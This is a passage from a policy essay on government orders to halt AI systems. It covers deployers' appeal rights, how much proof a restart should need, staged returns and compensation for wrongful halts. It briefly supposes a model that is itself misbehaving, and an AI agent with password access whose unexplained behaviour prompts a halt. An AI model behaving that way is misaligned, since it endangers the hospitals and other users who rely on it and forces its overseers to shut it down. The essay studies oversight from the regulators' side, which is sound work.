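A hospital that loses its prescription checker to a halt order has no right of appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act. The Act only requires the developer to tell users about the order where practicable. Users also couldn't use freedom of information law to see the nonpublic information that the developer had given the Secretary.

A deployer could try suing under general administrative law, as Legion LegalTech did in June, but the government would have a good defense in *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984). In that case, consumers challenged federal orders that raised the price of milk. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue, reasoning that Congress meant to exclude consumers because it had given milk handlers a way to object but had not given consumers one. A court could likewise conclude that a bill that mentions only the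 developer bars deployers from suing.

In the EU, a company challenging a decision addressed to someone else usually has to show that the decision affects it individually, which would be hard for one hospital among thousands. British courts are less strict, and a hospital would probably have enough of an interest to ask for judicial review.

Deployers could have a right to submit evidence in the developer's appeal without a right to bring their own. The developer doesn't know which patients are at risk, so an appeal without deployers' evidence would leave out much of the harm from the halt. But if ten thousand deployers could each appeal, the Secretary would spend the emergency responding to them, and a halt that is right for the whole country could still be bad for most of them. The regulators of hospitals and banks could collect the evidence so that the Secretary wouldn't have to read most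 of it.

### How much proof a restart should need

In principle, the same evidence threshold should govern halting a system and restarting it. If halting makes sense above a 1 per cent chance of danger, restarting makes sense once the chance has fallen below that. In practice, people tend to demand far more evidence to restart a system than they did to halt it.

Suppose both independent monitors from the earlier example have gone off, so the chance of danger is about 45 per cent and the official has halted the system. The developer runs a test that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes 1 time in 10. Each pass divides the odds of danger by ten. After one pass the chance is about 7.5 per cent, and after two it is 0.8 per cent, just below the threshold. If each test takes a week, the system should restart after two weeks.

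An official who wants to be 99.99 per cent sure that the model is safe needs four tests, and the halt lasts a month. One who wants certainty will wait for ever, because no number of passes brings the chance to zero. At $10 million an hour the extra fortnight costs $3.36 billion. (The real figure would be lower for businesses that had moved to another model by then and higher for hospitals whose staff were worn out.)

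Officials ask for so much before a restart partly because they fear blame. An official who restarts a system that then does harm has made a visible mistake, while other people bear the consequences of another week of waiting. Restarting can also feel like admitting that the halt was wrong. And a system that is switched off produces no new behaviour to examine, so the evidence stays as alarming as it was on the first day unless somebody arranges tests.

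There are also better reasons to wait before restarting. Customers suffer if a service stops, starts and stops again, so it is worth waiting until the chance of danger is comfortably below the threshold, just as a thermostat leaves a gap between switching the heating off and on. The official also now has time for checks she couldn't make in the emergency. In the example, where passing two tests brings the chance only just below the threshold, these reasons justify a third test but not asking the developer to prove that nothing can go wrong.

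Sobel's amendment could keep a safe system shut down after a false alarm. Before a data centre resumes work, its operator would have to report the incident and put measures in place to stop it happening again. This is sensible after a real attack, but if there was no attack, the operator would have to invent something to fix. The detailed regulations could avoid this by letting the operator restart as soon as somebody has shown that the alarm was false.

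### Ways to shorten a mistaken halt

If a halt order has an expiry date, the system can restart even if the official forgets about the order. The mining law works this way, but under the AI Kill Switch Act the developer must get the order lifted. Expiry achieves little when the same official can renew an order alone, as the American grid orders described earlier show, so someone else should decide on any extension, preferably a judge who has seen new evidence. Expiry also shouldn't force a developer to restart a system it still thinks is dangerous.

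A system can also return in stages, as Mythos 5 did. As with exemptions during a halt, hospitals should get the system back first if criminals were misusing a sound model, but last if the model itself was misbehaving, after it has spent some time on work where mistakes do little harm. A staged return also provides evidence that can't be gathered during a halt, as long as someone decides beforehand what result will allow the next stage to begin. Otherwise the first stage can last as long as the halt would have.

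Restarting a halted system doesn't always require knowing what went wrong. In January 2013 regulators grounded Boeing's 787 after batteries failed on two of the aircraft, one of which caught fire. Investigators still hadn't found the cause in April, when American regulators approved a new design that made it harder for a failure to spread between cells and put the battery in a steel box vented to the outside. Airlines could fly the 787 again because a battery fire could no longer endanger the aircraft. Operators could likewise restart an AI agent whose odd behaviour nobody can explain, after removing its access to the passwords that made the behaviour dangerous.

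Somebody other than the developer and the official should run the tests, since both have a stake in the result. California's panel suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire their own, according to the news outlet CalMatters. Auditors would no longer have to worry about pleasing a client, but after a state-ordered halt they would be checking the judgement of the officials who send them work. Choosing at random from a list of licensed auditors would help with both problems. The auditors also need a deadline, so that their check doesn't delay the restart further.

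### Who bears the loss

The customer usually bears the loss from a wrongful halt. A legal briefing on Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service if the law prohibits it or would make it materially more expensive to provide, and which exclude all liability for the consequences. If an order left a service legal but made it materially more expensive to run, the developer could therefore suspend it without owing anyone compensation. Such clauses are common in technology contracts.

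A large customer may be able to negotiate some compensation, but a small firm buying a standard service has little chance. The briefing also advises businesses to put similar exclusions in their own customers' contracts. If everyone follows that advice, the loss moves down the chain until it reaches somebody with no contract to protect them, such as a patient. Insurance may cover part of the loss. Some policies pay for business lost when computer systems fail, but cover often starts only after several hours, and many policies exclude losses caused by a government order. A bank could also face a regulatory penalty on top of its losses if it had no plan for losing a service it relied on.

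In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for federal employees' negligence, but not when the employee was exercising discretion over policy, even if the employee abused that discretion. A decision to halt an AI system in an emergency would almost certainly fall under this exception.

The other route is the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so an AI developer would struggle to win compensation for an eighteen-day halt.

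Its customers would have an even weaker claim. In October 1917 the government requisitioned all the steel plate that one company would produce in 1918, including plate that the Omnia Commercial Company had contracted to buy at a good price. Omnia sued for its lost profit. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and had only frustrated Omnia's contract. A hospital whose supplier's model is halted is in much the same position.

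### The tomato warning and the cucumber scare

In June 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration warned people not to eat certain kinds of raw tomato, which it suspected of causing a salmonella outbreak that eventually made more than 1,400 people ill. Tomato sales collapsed. The agency lifted the warning in July, and investigators traced much of the outbreak to peppers from Mexico. The tomato industry put its losses at more than $100 million.

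In *Dimare Fresh v. United States* (2015), a group of growers sought compensation on the grounds that a government food-safety warning was a taking of their property. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the warning hadn't stopped them from selling anything, and shoppers had chosen not to buy. Seaside Farm, a grower in South Carolina, sued for negligence instead and claimed about $15 million. Another appeals court rejected that claim in 2016 because the agency had discretion over when and how to warn the public. The court reasoned that if growers could sue over every warning that proved too broad, officials would be tempted to wait while people fell ill.

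A developer under a binding order to halt a model would at least not face the obstacle in *Dimare*. The ruling therefore gives officials a reason to request a halt instead of ordering one. If a minister announces that she has "concerns" about a model and the developer withdraws it to protect its reputation, customers lose just as much as they would under an order, but there is no order for a court to review and probably no taking to compensate. Any appeal or compensation scheme for AI halts should cover requests that developers have little practical choice but to obey.

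The EU treated its growers much better three years later. On 26 May 2011 the authorities in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers for an *E. coli* outbreak that eventually killed about fifty people. Within a week tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain, but people across Europe had already stopped buying salad vegetables, and Spanish growers said they were losing €200 million a week. Investigators later traced the outbreak to sprouted fenugreek seeds.

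In mid-June EU governments approved a fund of €210 million, which eventually cost about €227 million. Growers of cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuces, courgettes and peppers could claim up to about half the usual price for produce they had withdrawn or left unharvested. They didn't have to prove negligence, which is largely why the scheme could pay out so quickly. The money covered only part of their losses. It came from the EU's budget rather than Hamburg's, so it gave the officials who had named the wrong vegetable no financial reason to be more careful next time.

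### Whether compensation makes officials careful or slow

People who want the government to pay for wrongful halts argue that officials will be careless with other people's money if they don't have to pay for mistakes. The court in the Seaside Farm case feared that officials who might have to pay would hesitate to act. Both effects follow from the break-even formula, and which is stronger depends on how much of each loss in the formula the agency bears.

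Suppose a disaster would cost the agency $1 billion, including a dollar value for blame. That is 5 per cent of the $20 billion that a justified halt averts. If a wrongful halt costs the agency nothing, its threshold for halting is a zero probability of disaster, so it will halt on any suspicion. If it must pay the whole $200 million cost of a wrongful halt, its threshold is 200 / 1,200, or about 17 per cent, and it will ignore many alarms that it should act on. If it pays $10 million, its threshold is 10 / 1,010, or 0.99 per cent, which is the right threshold for society. So the agency should bear the same share of both losses, here 5 per cent, and a general fund can pay the other $190 million.

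Nobody could measure an agency's share of the blame that precisely, but the example shows that victims can receive full compensation even if the agency pays only a small part of it.

It is also doubtful that agencies respond to money this way. A central fund at the Treasury pays most judgments against the US government, so a judgment may barely affect the budget of the department at fault. Daryl Levinson, a legal scholar, argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that officials respond far more to votes and political pressure than to costs that fall on taxpayers. If he is right, compensation won't make officials much more careful or much slower to order a halt, so it has to be justified on grounds other than its effect on them.

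Fairness is one possible reason to compensate people for a halt. Compensation shifts the cost of a halt without adding to it. If officials in the earlier example halt systems at a 2 per cent chance of danger, an average of 49 in every 50 halts will be unnecessary. Those 49 cost $9.8 billion, and the other averts a net loss of $20 billion. Everyone gains from that policy on average, but the customers of the halted services bear its cost. If officials halted a model for everybody to stop one criminal, a fund that paid only for false alarms would give those customers nothing, because the alarm was real. A fair scheme would also pay for the unnecessary part of a halt that was too wide or too long.

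The other possible reason to pay compensation is to encourage developers to report alarms. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds that it destroys to stop bird flu, but not for birds that the disease has already killed, so a farmer who reports an infection early gets more money. Developers see most AI alarms first, and a developer that expects to lose $100 million over a false alarm has a reason not to report it. Paying compensation for halts that follow a prompt report would weaken that reason.

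Compensating people for losses can make them less careful about preventing those losses. After repeated bird flu outbreaks, the US Department of Agriculture began in late 2024 to require some poultry farms to pass an inspection of their precautions before they could receive further compensation. Similarly, a fund that compensates hospitals for wrongful AI halts could pay in full only if the hospital had tested a fallback in the past year, and the fund could pay for the first test. A hospital that had never tried working without the model would receive less, even though its patients might need the help more.
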